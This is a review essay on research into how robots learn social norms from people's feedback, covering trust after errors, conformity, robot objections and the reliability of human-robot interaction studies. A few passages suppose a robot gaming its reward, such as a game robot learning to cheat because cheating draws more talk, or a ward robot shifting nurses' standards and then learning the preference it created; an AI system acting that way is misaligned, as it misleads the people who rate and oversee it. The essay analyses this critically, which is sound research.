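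Both robots began by finding about half of the objects that students asked for. The forgetful robot then fell to about 27% and stayed there, while the other remained at about 50%. Students trusted the forgetful robot significantly less in every later session than in the first, but their trust in the other robot did not change significantly. On a scale from 1 to 5, trust averaged 1.87 for the forgetful robot and 2.83 for the other over all the sessions.

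A larger study of the same system, with 60 people and 300 sessions, also found that people trusted the robot less when it forgot. They came to see it as less competent and less usable as well.

These results limit how much we can expect from interactive teaching. All the students taught their robot directly, yet those whose robot got worse still lost trust in it. Teaching may have reduced that loss, but the experiment could not test this because it had no group that only watched. Ayub and colleagues also point out that Chi and Malle's 2023 study did not use a physical robot.

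It is less clear that forgetting itself lowered trust. The forgetful robot was also wrong more often, and people might have trusted it just as little if it had never learned the objects. To find out, researchers would have to compare it with a robot that was equally inaccurate from the start. Forgetting could well be worse, because it wastes the teacher's work and makes the robot harder to predict. If the medication robot has knocked correctly for a month, a nurse will stop watching it at the door. She may then be unprepared if a lesson about night deliveries overwrites the one about knocking.

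The students who taught the forgetful robot rated their workload at 28 out of 100, and the other group rated theirs at 26, a difference that was not statistically significant. Low effort is therefore not enough to keep people's trust, and a hospital couldn't detect the problem by asking staff whether the robot was a burden to teach.

### Getting used to mistakes

People sometimes regain trust in a robot even while it keeps making mistakes. *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024) examined robots that made deliberate errors while washing people in bed or feeding them. Younger adults trusted the washing robot less when the errors began, but their trust returned to its original level even though the errors continued. Their trust in the feeding robot fell and stayed low.

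After experiencing the washing errors, participants may have reasonably decided they were harmless. A badly aimed spoon might be harder to get used to. The recovery in trust is not evidence that the robot improved. A researcher who measured trust only at the beginning and end of the washing task could have concluded that the errors made no difference.

People's reactions could mislead a hospital robot that uses them to learn norms. Patients may stop objecting when it enters without knocking because they no longer expect better. If they also say they trust it, they may mean only that it delivers the right medication. The robot could get good ratings for reliability while still breaking a norm that everyone on the ward would like it to follow.

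A robot could try to regain trust after a failure by apologising. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) measured people's trust at the start, after the robot succeeded, after it failed, after it apologised, and after a short period of reflection. The robot used facial expressions and sound, and carried out tasks modelled on construction work. People gained more trust after a success, lost less after a failure, and responded better to the apology when the robot was delivering things than when it was giving information.

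Responses also varied with age. People aged 18 to 24 reacted strongly to both success and failure, and soon lost the trust that the apology had restored, whereas those aged 25 to 30 kept it. People over 30 gained less trust from success and clearly penalised failure. These patterns may not hold for other groups or tasks, but they suggest that trust measured immediately after an apology may not last.

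People who were optimistic about the robot largely accepted a single error and didn't much care whether it apologised. Pessimistic people cared more about seeing it correct the mistake than about how it expressed regret. The difference between apologising and correcting the mistake would also matter when a robot breaks a norm. A patient woken by the robot may appreciate an apology, but knocking the next time would be better evidence that the robot has learned something.

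### Cheating, cursing and insults

The errors so far were mostly failures to do a job, but a robot can also do its job well while treating people badly. In *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot* (2020), Yasuda, Doheny and colleagues had 80 people each play 30 rounds of rock-paper-scissors with a robot. Depending on the group, the robot cheated, cursed or insulted the player. In a fourth group, it stretched its hand, which broke no norm. This helped the researchers distinguish reactions to a norm violation from reactions to any interruption of the game.

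People had strong emotional reactions to all three violations, but only cheating led them to speak more words to the robot and made them more likely to describe it afterwards as an agent, meaning roughly something that acts on purpose. This may be because cheating changes who wins, so the robot seems to be trying to get something, while a player can dismiss an insult as a recording.

None of these measures shows whether people trust or like the robot. Someone who talks more to a cheating robot may find the cheating funny, or may be telling it to stop. Seeing the robot as an agent could also make people trust it less, because an agent might cheat again on purpose.

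In one part of the shopping mall study, Sota was rewarded for getting people to talk. A game-playing robot with the same reward could learn to cheat, because cheating was the only violation that made people say more.

Emotional reactions would be more useful than words to a robot that could recognise disapproval, because all three violations produced them. The robot still couldn't tell from these reactions which norm it had broken. It might learn that from what people said, if it could understand them, but people did not say significantly more in response to cursing or insults. A robot that waited for verbal criticism might therefore learn that cheating is wrong and miss the other two norms.

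### When an expressive robot misbehaves

Designers often give robots gestures and eye contact to make people comfortable with them. *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment, published in *Science Robotics*, on what happens when such a robot starts to behave badly. Fifty people talked and made decisions with a Pepper robot. Half met an expressive version that made eye contact, gestured and nodded, while the other half met one that stayed motionless.

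Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes* describes sessions of about two and a half hours in which a hidden operator controlled both versions of Pepper from a script. All the participants were men, and each had three interactions with the robot. The first was four minutes of small talk about subjects such as travel or music. In the second, the participant imagined being stranded on a desert island and chose one of three items to help him survive, and Pepper then argued for an item he hadn't chosen. In the third, he ranked five paintings, heard Pepper's criticism and could change his ranking.

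Pepper behaved well in the first two interactions, but in the third it interrupted, made irrelevant remarks, asked the man to repeat himself and gave illogical reasons for its advice. The researchers asked the men about trust and rapport after each interaction, and used video recordings to count how often they changed a decision to match Pepper's suggestion. The researchers call this measure of compliance the robot's influence.

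People engaged more with the expressive version of the robot Pepper than with the plain one. Once Pepper began making errors, its influence fell by more than half, and trust in both versions dropped sharply. Frank Krueger, one of the researchers, concluded that errors hurt a charming robot more than a plain one.

The evidence is unclear on whether errors damage trust more when a robot is expressive. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* reports that trust fell faster and further for the expressive robot. But Ayaz and colleagues write that errors damaged trust and reduced influence whether or not Pepper was expressive, and that expressiveness instead changed how people's brains responded. Drexel University attributes the loss of more than half to Pepper's errors, not specifically to errors by the expressive version. Its announcement does report that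 the decline in trust was reflected in people's decisions when the robot was expressive, whereas trust and behaviour were only loosely connected when it was motionless.

This difference is a good reason to treat trust and compliance separately. If the motionless robot's influence also fell but did not closely follow trust, people must have had other reasons for ignoring its advice. One obvious reason is that Pepper's arguments made no sense in the third interaction. Someone who trusted Pepper as much as before could still have found a bad argument unconvincing. The fall in influence therefore reflects people's opinions of both the robot and what it had just said.

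The experiment also combined different kinds of failure. Interrupting someone breaks a norm, while giving illogical advice is mainly a failure of ability. Because Pepper did both in the same interaction, we can't tell from the results how much trust it lost for being rude. And since the errors always came last, some of the decline in trust might have come from tiredness or boredom after two rounds of similar tasks. A group whose third interaction had no errors would have helped rule this out.

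The general finding is still plausible, since people would be unlikely to go on trusting a robot that interrupted them and talked nonsense. The experiment also gives no sign that a more engaging robot keeps people's trust better when it makes mistakes. According to DT Next's *New brain study*, an edited version of the researchers' article, designers often assume otherwise, expecting lifelike behaviour to build trust that will help a robot when it fails.

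### What the brain and hormone measurements can't show

The researchers wanted to know whether people experienced Pepper's errors as technical faults or as violations by a social partner. To find out, they had each man wear a forehead sensor that tracked oxygen levels in his brain using functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which, unlike MRI, works while people sit up and talk. They also took saliva samples at three points to measure oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding.

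When the expressive robot made errors, activity rose in two areas at the front of the brain, the dorsolateral and medial prefrontal cortex, and the two became more closely coordinated. The researchers did not find this pattern with the motionless robot. In the expressive group, they also found a series of statistical links:

closer coordination → higher oxytocin → lower trust → less influence

Ayaz and colleagues interpret oxytocin as a sign of suspicion instead of affection, and suggest that people's brains treated the errors as social violations. This is an interesting hypothesis, but the measurements can't establish it, because brain areas have more than one function. According to DT Next, the dorsolateral area flags broken expectations and the medial area helps people infer others' intentions. A man could notice that Pepper's argument was nonsense, and wonder what it was trying to say,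 without feeling that a social partner had let him down.

A direct test would need other comparisons. The men could also have talked with a person who made the same errors, and with an expressive robot that had an obvious mechanical fault, such as a stuck arm. If their brain activity was similar in response to the rude person and the rude robot, but different in response to the stuck arm, that would be much better evidence that they were reacting to a broken norm.

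The oxytocin results are even harder to interpret. Drexel University reports that oxytocin rose during the errors with both versions of Pepper, although the brain pattern appeared only with the expressive one, so the rise alone can't show that people were responding to betrayal by a lifelike partner. It might reflect stress or effort. It might also reflect the timing of the measurement, since the errors came at the same stage of every session.

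The arrows could also mislead, because they show which measurements predicted others, not what caused what. For example, being interrupted might have annoyed some men more than others, and that annoyance might have separately raised their oxytocin and reduced their trust. The researchers describe these analyses as exploratory, meaning they suggest explanations for later experiments to test. The expressive group also had only 25 men. In a group that size, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.4 to be statistically significant, so a study this small will tend to miss weak links and exaggerate the ones it finds.

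The researchers acknowledge that they studied only young men and one model of robot, and that the sensor covers only the front of the brain. They want to test whether the results hold for women, other ages and other cultures, and whether Pepper could regain trust by admitting its mistakes. Another experiment could separate rudeness from bad advice. One Pepper could interrupt people but give them good reasons, while another listened politely but gave bad ones. If people followed the rude robot's advice but rated it as less ethical, their compliance would show that they still thought it competent, and only the ratings would show that it had broken a norm.

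## Do robots change the norms of the people around them?

A robot that learns from people's ratings is meant to learn a norm they already hold. But people also pick up norms from those they work with, and a robot that spends every day on a hospital ward may influence the nurses there. If it changes what they find acceptable, their later feedback will partly reflect the robot's own earlier behaviour. The robot could then fit in well without ever having learned the nurses' original norm.

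### Three robots and an obvious mistake

Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018), in *Children conform, adults resist*, tested whether a group of robots can put people under social pressure. They used a method that the psychologist Solomon Asch devised in 1951. A participant has the easy task of saying which of three lines is the same length as a fourth. But several other people, who are secretly working for the experimenter, answer first, and in 12 of the 18 rounds they all give the same wrong answer. Asch's participants went along with it 32% of the time. A review of 133 later studies found that adults have become less likely to conform since the 1950s.

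Vollmer and colleagues tested 60 adults in three groups of 20. Participants in one group answered alone, those in another answered after three people, and those in the third answered after three Nao robots. Participants made more mistakes when the three people gave wrong answers, and 83% of those mistakes matched those three people's answers. The robots' wrong answers had no detectable effect.

The researchers then tested 43 children aged 7 to 9 at a primary school in the Plymouth area, 21 of them alone and 22 with the robots. According to the University of Plymouth, children tested alone scored 87% and those tested with the robots scored 75%, though it doesn't say whether these figures cover all 18 rounds. When the robots were wrong, 74% of the children's mistakes matched the robots' answer. Children choosing at random between the two wrong lines would have matched it about half the time.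 In the six rounds when the robots answered correctly, the children with them were no less accurate than those alone, so the robots weren't simply distracting them.

The adults' resistance may not extend to other robots. Smithsonian Magazine reports that they told the researchers afterwards they had assumed the robots were malfunctioning or not advanced enough. Tony Belpaeme, one of the researchers, called the robots "too small, too toylike" to be influential. The experiment didn't test how children answer after a group of other children, so it can't show whether robots influence children more or less than their friends do. The children may also have been deferring to the adult who had brought the robots and treated them as fellow participants.

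Psychologists call this behaviour normative conformity, meaning that people go along with a group to be accepted. But the children were judging the lengths of lines, not what people ought to do. They also answered aloud, and people in Asch's experiments tended to resist the group when they could write their answers privately, so some of the children may have known that the robots were wrong. The experiment therefore shows that robots can change what children say, but not that they can change children's norms. Influencing what children say would still be a problem for robots that learn from it. If several robots agreed that it was fine to interrupt a game, a child might say so too, and the robots would record this as her opinion.

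### A question that implies consent

Adults might be easier to influence when they can't check the answer by looking at a line. *Agency and Influence* (Jackson, 2022) reports two experiments Jackson ran with Tom Williams on what happens when a robot responds to an improper command by asking for details.

Suppose a visitor tells the medication robot to read out "the patient's file", and it asks, "The patient in bed three or bed four?" People normally ask such a question only if the answer affects what they will do next, so the robot seems willing to read out one of the files, even if it is programmed to refuse in either case. Robots can make this mistake because their programs typically work out what an ambiguous phrase refers to before checking whether the command is permissible.

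In the first experiment, 60 people read about a robot standing in front of two computers, described as important laboratory equipment. They rated from 1 to 7 how permissible it would be for the robot to destroy one of the computers, and how permissible they thought the robot would consider this. Then 31 of them imagined telling the robot to destroy "the computer" and hearing it ask whether they meant the one on the left or the one on the right. The other 29 imagined the same exchange about inspecting a computer. Everyone then answered both questions again.

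The second experiment used films of a person talking to a Pepper robot, and the improper command was to knock over a computer. The 58 participants clearly disapproved of this at first, with average ratings of around 2. Ratings then rose more among people who watched the improper command and the robot's question than among people who watched the exchange about inspection. The difference was about one standard deviation (a measure of how much ratings vary between people), which researchers conventionally call a large effect, but the data were consistent with anything from about 0.5 to 1.6 standard deviations. The effect on what people thought the robot believed was about the same size.

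Jackson also calculated how well the second experiment replicated the first. The new data on people's own views were about 2,100 times more likely if there was an effect like the one in the first experiment than if there was none. This is strong evidence that people's ratings changed, and that the change didn't depend on whether they read about the robot or saw it. However, both experiments came from the same laboratory.

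It is less clear that the robot's question caused the change. The two groups heard different commands as well as different questions, and Jackson acknowledges that the command alone might explain the result. If a polite person in a laboratory calmly asks a robot to knock over a computer, viewers may decide that the computer must be broken, without changing their minds about the norm against damaging equipment. To separate these explanations, researchers need to keep the command the same and vary only the robot's reply.

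The ratings also concerned what the robot was allowed to do, so they don't show that people would have been more forgiving of a colleague who knocked over a computer. Jackson leaves open how long the effect lasts and whether it changes what people do.

Jackson also designed a program to prevent the problem. When a command is ambiguous, the program simulates each possible meaning to see whether the robot could carry it out without doing anything forbidden. If several meanings pass, the robot asks only about those. If only one passes, the robot says it assumes the person meant that one and goes ahead. If none passes, it explains why. For example, when someone tells it to destroy "the notebook" and there are two notebooks, it replies that it can't destroy either because destroying things is forbidden. Jackson reports that an experiment with human participants indicated that this approach reduced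 both misreadings of the robot's intentions and people's tendency to take the norm less seriously.

The second rule could still cause trouble on a ward. If a nurse asks for "the tablets" and the robot is allowed to fetch only one of two bottles, it will assume she wants that one. The robot says so, but she has to be listening to catch a mistake.

### How should a robot object?

A robot that says nothing when someone breaks a norm may also seem to approve. In *We Don't Ask Such Things*, Mott, Smith and colleagues studied how a robot should word its objections. Their 2026 online experiment with 200 people repeated a 2024 laboratory experiment with only 31 students from an engineering university.

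In both experiments, two people called Sam and Riley are building circuits with a robot that keeps their score and gives them the codes they need to collect their pay. When Sam leaves the room, Riley asks the robot to do something improper, which is either to tamper with the pay codes, help Riley cheat, join in bullying Sam, or play a prank. The robot objects in one of four ways. The online participants each watched four short films, which between them included every request and every type of objection once. The table gives their average ratings on scales from 1 to 7:

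| Type of objection | Harshness | Effectiveness | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt: states the objection plainly | 3.83 | 5.17 | 5.76 |
| Formal: apologises or refers to rules | 2.25 | 5.13 | 6.14 |
| Chummy: informal, appeals to being on the same side | 3.18 | 4.63 | 5.24 |
| Hinting: generalises or understates | 3.13 | 4.05 | 5.14 |

Participants thought the two direct approaches, blunt and formal, would be more effective than the other two, and they considered the formal one most appropriate. Hints, which people often use to soften criticism, worked badly for the robot. One participant complained that "it didn't even give a yes or no".

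Mott and colleagues conclude that robots should practise "bounded proportionality", objecting more strongly to worse violations but always in direct language. Their results support directness better than proportionality. People noticed when an objection was too mild for the offence, on average finding the responses to pay tampering too polite and those to the prank about right. But this hardly changed which objections they thought would work, since they preferred direct language for every offence. The evidence was inconclusive on whether the most appropriate type of objection depended on the offence.

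These effectiveness ratings are also only predictions by people who had watched a film of about ten seconds. The experiment didn't measure whether a person in Riley's position would behave better afterwards.

Participants' comments suggest that this could depend on more than wording. Some wanted to know whether Riley had made such requests before, whether the robot would report them, and what authority it had over the team. A nurse would probably hear "I can't do that" differently if the robot reported to her manager. She might also give it high ratings to stay out of trouble, and the robot would then learn very little from them.

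A robot that objects effectively could do harm if it has learned the wrong norm. If it didn't know the ward's night rule, for example, its objections might lead some nurses to start knocking on sleeping patients' doors again.

### Cheating a robot that can't learn

People may also treat a robot less honestly if they think it learns slowly. University of Turku's *Are you willing to steal from a robot?* (2026) describes a series of studies in which participants imagined that a grocery cashier had accidentally undercharged them. The cashier was either a person or a robot, described as either a fast or a slow learner. Participants were more dishonest with the slow-learning robot than with the fast-learning one, but the human cashier's learning speed made no difference.

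The underlying research appears to be a conference poster by Buttazzoni, Drosinou and colleagues (2026), in *Robots' Ability to Learn from Errors*. They found in an online survey that people were more willing to report a billing error if the robot could learn, and that people's emotions partly explained the difference. The published abstract doesn't give the number of participants or the size of the effect. Participants had no money at stake, and what they said they would do in an imaginary shop may differ from what they would do in a real one.

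People may sometimes keep quiet about a robot cashier's error because there is less point in reporting it if the robot will only repeat it, rather than because they hold lower moral standards towards robots. The same reasoning should apply to a human cashier who learns slowly, but people may also speak up to keep a human from getting into trouble when money is missing. Researchers could test this by telling participants that the shop never blames its cashiers for errors.

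Making a robot seem kinder may not make people more honest with it. In a doctoral thesis on dishonesty towards robots, Petisca found that how caring a robot was did not affect how dishonest people expected themselves or others to be. People with more negative attitudes towards robots expected more dishonesty from themselves and from others.

A robot that learns from people could fail to improve because it seems unable to learn. Nurses who believe that it will never improve have little reason to correct it.

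### A hypothetical feedback loop

Now suppose the robot does learn, and its behaviour also changes the nurses' standards. In this invented example, they rate it from 1 to 10. When it knocks and waits for an answer, they always give it 7. On one visit in five, it knocks and goes straight in, which is a mild breach of the ward's norm, and in the first month they give this a 6. As they get used to it, their rating rises by half a point each month, reaching 7.5 in the fourth month. Going straight in now scores higher than waiting, so the robot's program selects it on most visits. The nurses then see it far more often and become still more tolerant.

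The robot helped create the preference that it then learned, but someone who looked only at the ratings would conclude that it had learned what the ward already wanted. This could be harmless, or even an improvement, if waiting for an answer had never served much purpose, but none of the ratings came from the patients the robot walks in on.

The loop could also make nurses stricter with the robot, since Ayaz and colleagues found that people became more suspicious of a robot that made errors. Even if nurses became more lenient, they might expect less of the robot but still hold each other to the same norm, and object if a colleague walked in on a patient.

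None of the experiments on influence described above measured the complete loop, in which a robot learns from people whose norms it also changes. Vollmer and colleagues' robots followed a script, the people in Jackson's and Mott's online experiments read about robots or watched films of them, and the Turku participants imagined a cashier. The researchers measured people's responses but did not use them to train a robot. Sota, the robot in the Japanese shopping mall, did learn from people's ratings, but the raters were passing visitors, so it had little time to change their standards.

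To measure the whole loop, researchers could give the same robot to many small teams for several weeks and randomly assign each team to one of three versions:

- **Compliant:** it always waits for an answer.
- **Fixed:** it goes straight in on one visit in five throughout.
- **Learning:** it starts like the fixed version, then learns from the team's ratings.

If teams with the fixed robot became more tolerant than those with the compliant one, the robot's behaviour must have influenced them. If tolerance rose further with the learning robot, the loop would be amplifying that influence. Because members of a team also influence each other, the researchers would have to compare whole teams and would need a lot of them. It would be safer to start with volunteers in a mock ward than with real patients.

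Every week, the participants would also privately rate the same films, some of the robot going straight in and others of a human colleague doing so. Because the films stay the same, the researchers could tell a change in people's standards from a change in the robot's behaviour. Their ratings of the colleague would show whether the norm itself had weakened or people had only come to expect less of the robot.

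The researchers could then train two new copies of the learning program, one on the first week's ratings of the robot films and the other on the last week's. If only the second copy learned to go straight in, the change in people's standards would have been large enough to change what a robot learns from them. The researchers could also ask the teams to rate the films again a month after the robot left, to see whether the change lasted.

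## How far can the results of these studies be trusted?

Experiments that compare whole teams need a lot of participants, and many human-robot interaction (HRI) studies recruit too few even for simpler questions. Small sample size is the easiest weakness to measure, but it may not be the most serious one for research on norms.

### Too few people

Suppose researchers want to know whether nurses trust a robot more after teaching it than after only watching it learn. They put 20 nurses in each group and compare the average trust ratings. They can express the size of the difference as

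d = (teachers' average − watchers' average) / standard deviation

By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The power of an experiment is the probability that it will give a statistically significant result if the difference is real. With 20 nurses per group, the power to detect a medium effect is only 34% (in a two-sided test at the usual 5% level), so the researchers would miss the effect about two times in three. To reach the usual target of 80%, they would need 64 nurses per group.

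Leichtmann and colleagues (2022), in *Crisis Ahead?*, collected sample sizes from meta-analyses, which combine the results of many earlier studies. The figures are for all the participants in a study, not for each group:

| Subject of the meta-analysis | Mean sample | Median sample |
|---|---|---|
| Children's trust in robots | 46.5 | 29 |
| Personal space around robots | 48.1 | 37 |
| Design of robots at work | 27.7 | 22 |
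| Unease at robots that look almost human | not given | 21 |

A study that splits 29 people into two groups has about a 26% chance of detecting a medium effect. Other reviews report larger average samples. *Personality in Healthcare Human Robot Interaction (H-HRI)* (2020) gives a mean of 44.7 participants, and *A Review of Personality in Human Robot Interactions* (2020) gives a mean of 60 across 84 studies, whose sample sizes vary enormously.

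These numbers are less worrying when each person meets both versions of the robot, because each person's reactions to the two can then be compared. In a typical case, 34 people would be enough to detect a medium effect with 80% power. But Hauser and colleagues point out that studies of chance encounters nearly always need separate groups, since a passer-by can only be surprised by a robot once.

Senft and colleagues tested their robot tutor with 25 children per group. With such low statistical power, the similar test scores don't rule out a difference that a teacher would care about. *A study on the effects of mixed explicit and implicit communications* (2024) is unusual in discussing this problem openly. It includes a calculation that an experiment with 25 participants would clearly support one of its main hypotheses only 41% of the time.

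Low power also makes positive results less reliable. With 20 people per group, a difference has to reach about 0.64 to be statistically significant. If the true difference is 0.5, every significant result in the right direction will exaggerate it by at least 28%. Low power also raises the share of positive findings that are false. If researchers test 100 ideas at 34% power and only ten are right, they will confirm three or four of the right ones and four or five of the wrong ones. More than half of their positive findings will then be false, compared with about a third at 80% power.

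Collecting more data doesn't necessarily make a result more reliable. Song and colleagues' study included 1,400 encounters in a shopping mall but only one run per reward, so it has a sample of one for what each reward teaches a robot.

Researchers can calculate the sample size they need in advance and preregister the study by publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. Leichtmann and colleagues also recommend sharing the work between laboratories, because few have the resources to run 128 sessions with a physical robot.

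### When researchers repeat an experiment

In psychology, researchers repeated 100 experiments in a large project published in 2015 and judged that only 39 had replicated. HRI has had no comparable project, but the few replication attempts so far are not reassuring.

Ullman, Aladia and Malle (2021) doubted one of their own findings because the original study had only 42 participants. They repeated the study with 140 people and a different robot, with 200 people and the same robot, and with 396 people online. According to Leichtmann and colleagues, all three attempts failed to reproduce most of the original results, and Ullman's team concluded that their main finding had been a false positive. Chi and Malle's study of trust during teaching had 220 participants, about five times as many as the original study.

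Irfan, Kennedy and colleagues (2018), in *Social Psychology and Human-Robot Interaction*, wanted to compare how being watched by two different robots affects people's performance, but they never used a robot. They first checked whether a human observer has the effect that psychologists have reported for over a century. In one experiment, 45 people matched shapes and answered questions about a story, either alone or with an observer in the room. In another, 31 people did sums for money on a computer that showed them each answer first, supposedly because of a bug. Judging by response times, participants cheated in 24.4% of rounds with an observer and 22.1% without one. They found no significant effect on performance or cheating in either experiment.

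Irfan and colleagues' failure to find the effect is weak evidence against it. They cite a meta-analysis in which the average effect size ranges from 0.03 to 0.36, depending on the task and the measure. Even at 0.36, they would have needed more than 120 people per group to detect it. Their result is more useful as a warning to HRI researchers who assume that an effect from a psychology textbook will appear in a small experiment with a robot.

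An incidental finding of the second experiment was that people who were alone felt more observed than people with an observer sitting opposite them. If participants feel watched whenever they are in a study, they may be polite to a robot for the experimenter's benefit.

Some replications have succeeded. In *A three-site reproduction of the Joint Simon Effect with the NAO robot*, Strait, Lier and colleagues (2020) worked with teams in Germany, the United States and Mexico to study an effect that suggests people work more effectively with humanlike robots than with machine-like ones. Leichtmann and colleagues count the main hypothesis as replicated. Lost data left a second hypothesis, about how people perceived the robot, untested at two sites. In *Building Long-Term Human–Robot Relationships*, Laban, Kappas and colleagues (2023) studied people who confided in a robot over time, and the same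 lead researcher reported the same findings in a 2025 study with informal caregivers.

None of these replications tested whether a robot had learned a norm. The workshop page *Towards Conducting Non-Trivial, Multi-Site Replication Studies of Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2024), from the robotics conference IEEE RO-MAN, described the size of the field's replication problem as "yet unknown". The following year's workshop, *Best Practices for Enabling Reproducible & Replicable Studies in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), proposed a "Many Robots" project in which laboratories would repeat important experiments together. The organisers were still deciding which experiments to choose.

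### The person behind the robot

Larger samples won't make results more trustworthy if a hidden operator controls the behaviour that people judge. In 2012, Laurel Riek proposed guidelines for reporting these "Wizard of Oz" studies. Wang, Xu and colleagues reviewed 86 studies of robots that use large language models in *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (2026). They found that the technique "remains prevalent", partly because the models are unreliable. In some studies, an experimenter approves the model's replies before the robot speaks.

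Hidden control is a sensible way to study people's reactions. In *RFM-HRI* (2026), an operator secretly ran a robotic crash cart, a trolley of emergency supplies, and made it fail in four different ways while participants believed it was autonomous. The researchers wanted to see how people respond to each kind of failure, so it didn't matter that the failures were staged.

Help from a human operator matters a great deal in a study of learning, because the operator already knows the norms. Suppose a robot makes an inappropriate choice on 20% of its visits to patients, and an operator catches half of these mistakes before the patients see them. The patients see a robot that behaves appropriately on 90% of visits, and a paper that reports only what they saw will overstate how well the robot has learned the norms. The operator may also be quicker to help the version of the robot that she expects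 to do better.

Researchers can deal with this by recording what the robot would have done before anyone corrected it. Senft and colleagues did something similar when they tested their tutor without supervision. Their teacher also didn't know what result they expected. Researchers should at least report what the operator could see, which actions she controlled and how often she intervened. Esterwood, Andriella and Pridham have proposed a standard format for reporting such details in an appendix. *A Decade of Human-Robot Interaction Through Immersive Lenses* (2026), a review of social robots in virtual and augmented reality, found that many of these robots still depend on hidden operators and scripted dialogue, so it recommends a similar checklist.

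### A new machine for a short time

Most participants meet a robot only once, and many have never met one before. They may laugh at an interruption that would annoy them on the tenth day, or give feedback just to see what happens. Cobot's users gave this kind of feedback for a while and then mostly stopped. *Designing Robots for Families* (Xu, Michaelis and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research finding that families' use of a robot also tends to drop soon after it arrives.

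Novelty is a particular problem for norm learning because norms still apply after the novelty wears off. If a nurse lets a new robot walk in on her because she is curious about it, the robot may learn that it doesn't need to knock. Researchers can't discover this mistake if the study ends that afternoon.

Longer studies are the obvious remedy, but they also give a robot time to change a community's norms. Researchers therefore have to measure those norms before the robot arrives and after it leaves.

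### Whose norms?

In *Not Only WEIRD but "Uncanny"?*, Seaborn and colleagues (2023) reviewed 827 studies from the field's main conference between 2006 and 2022. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) Only 259 of the studies, or 31%, reported their location, and 74 reported the participants' nationalities. About three quarters of the reported locations were in Western countries. The United States appeared 112 times and Japan 42 times, while China and India appeared once each.

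To measure how well each country was represented, the researchers used the ratio

ψ = country's share of participants / country's share of world population

A ratio of 1 means that a country supplied as many participants as expected from its population. The ratio was about 15 for the United States and 0.1 for India. These ratios are rough because only a small minority of studies reported nationality.

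Malle and colleagues' definition ties every norm to a community, so a narrow sample can be the right one for research on norms, even though it would be a flaw in research on vision or reaction times. Someone studying how a robot learns the norms of a ward in Ohio should recruit people from that ward. A narrow sample becomes a problem when researchers present their findings as what "people" consider appropriate, or don't say where the participants came from. In more than two thirds of the studies, readers couldn't tell from the paper which country's norms it described.

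*Calling for Backup* (2026) examines how 59 children, all but three of them Portuguese, reacted to a robot's errors. The results may not apply to children in Brazil or Korea, but because the paper reports nationality, readers at least know which children the results describe. Running the same study in several countries would be more informative, especially if the robot learned something different in each.

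### Answers in place of actions

Questionnaires are quick and cheap, and HRI researchers use them constantly. But a rating of how polite or pleasant a robot seems doesn't measure whether it broke a norm. Leichtmann and colleagues also found that some researchers wrote their own scales without reporting evidence that the scales measured what they were supposed to. Researchers are starting to check the scales more carefully. The hac lab's *hac & hri labs at HRI 2026 in Edinburgh* (2026) lists a validation of the widely used Negative Attitudes toward Robots Scale among its new papers.

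Testing several scales from one questionnaire also makes a false positive more likely. If researchers test five independent scales at the 5% level and the robot has no effect on any of them, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. They can avoid this increase by naming their main measure in advance or by using a stricter test.

Watching what people do is better evidence than asking them. In Hauser and colleagues' door experiment, for example, the online ratings were a poor predictor of how rarely people would help the silent robot in person. A researcher who wants to know whether people demand that a robot knock should see whether they object when it enters without knocking.

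Moving from a screen to a physical robot can also change a result, and it's often hard to tell why. Leichtmann and colleagues describe an attempt to repeat a live robot experiment in virtual reality. The original effect didn't appear, but with 38 participants, the difference could easily have been due to chance.

Studies with physical robots can also lose participants when the robot fails. *Meet My Sidekick!* (2026) recruited 45 people and excluded nine because the robot failed or participants made errors in the surveys, which left 12 in each of three groups. Excluding failed sessions is reasonable in a study of how people respond to a working robot, but a study of whether a robot can learn on a ward would need to count those failures in its results.

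### Four days in eight homes

Xu and colleagues left such failures in their study. They lent a wheeled robot called Temi, which worked without an operator, to eight families for four days. Each family had already helped design the reminders, such as telling the children to brush their teeth or put away their phones at dinner. The robot drove to a place where a reminder might be needed and took a picture. If it detected a person or a relevant object, it sent the picture to a VLM, which judged whether it was the right time for the reminder.

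The robot delivered 77 reminders, from two in one home to 25 in another. In one home it never left its charging dock. In four others it failed to dock properly, and the battery ran out without anyone noticing. It gave a daughter a reminder meant for her mother, and told a boy who was reading a book with a friend to limit his screen time. It also misjudged how messy a playroom was because a door was closed.

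The families' behavior also changed during the study. One girl fell ill, which changed her mornings and bedtimes. Another family started eating on the patio, where the robot couldn't remind them about their phones. One boy took his iPad upstairs, possibly to escape reminders about screen time, and another said, "shut up, robot". Still, most families found the reminders helpful, and several parents liked handing the nagging over to something neutral.

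Temi followed rules that the families had given it and didn't learn norms from their reactions. But each of these problems would have damaged a program that did:

- **Mistaken identity:** If a robot confuses people, one nurse's repeated complaints about humming may look like agreement among several.
- **Lost time:** A robot whose battery always runs out in the evening gets no feedback from the night staff. It may then apply the day staff's norms at night.
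- **Avoidance:** If a child leaves the room to escape a reminder, the robot sees no more screen time and may conclude that the reminder worked.

A laboratory usually prevents all three problems, because the experimenter knows who is in the room, charges the robot between sessions and asks the participant to stay. The home study shows that these problems can occur within four days, but it can't show how common they are, because it had only eight families, mostly white and with above-average incomes.

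### Problems that come with norms

In many of the experiments, one person represented a whole community, so the lessons reflected only that person's opinion, however many there were. A single student taught Senft and colleagues' robot tutor, and an experimenter was the only source of norms for Ayub and Wagner's robot.

Suppose a researcher picks nurses at random and asks them whether the robot must knock. If she asks one and the answer is yes, the 95% confidence interval for the share of nurses who agree runs from 2.5% to 100%, so she has learned almost nothing. If she asks ten and all say yes, it runs from 69% to 100%, and with 30 it runs from 88% to 100%. If she asked only the first nurse 30 times, the interval would still run from 2.5% to 100%.

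Researchers also tend to decide the right answer themselves. This can be harmless when the task is practical. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026), people bet on whether a robot would succeed, and the researchers' definition of success determined what they won. Only 19 of the 326 participants (6%) judged success differently. But it is harder to agree on whether a robot has interrupted someone rudely than on whether it has picked up a water bottle. The tests of large pretrained models also use scripted residents and model judges, so their scores depend even less directly on what a real community thinks.

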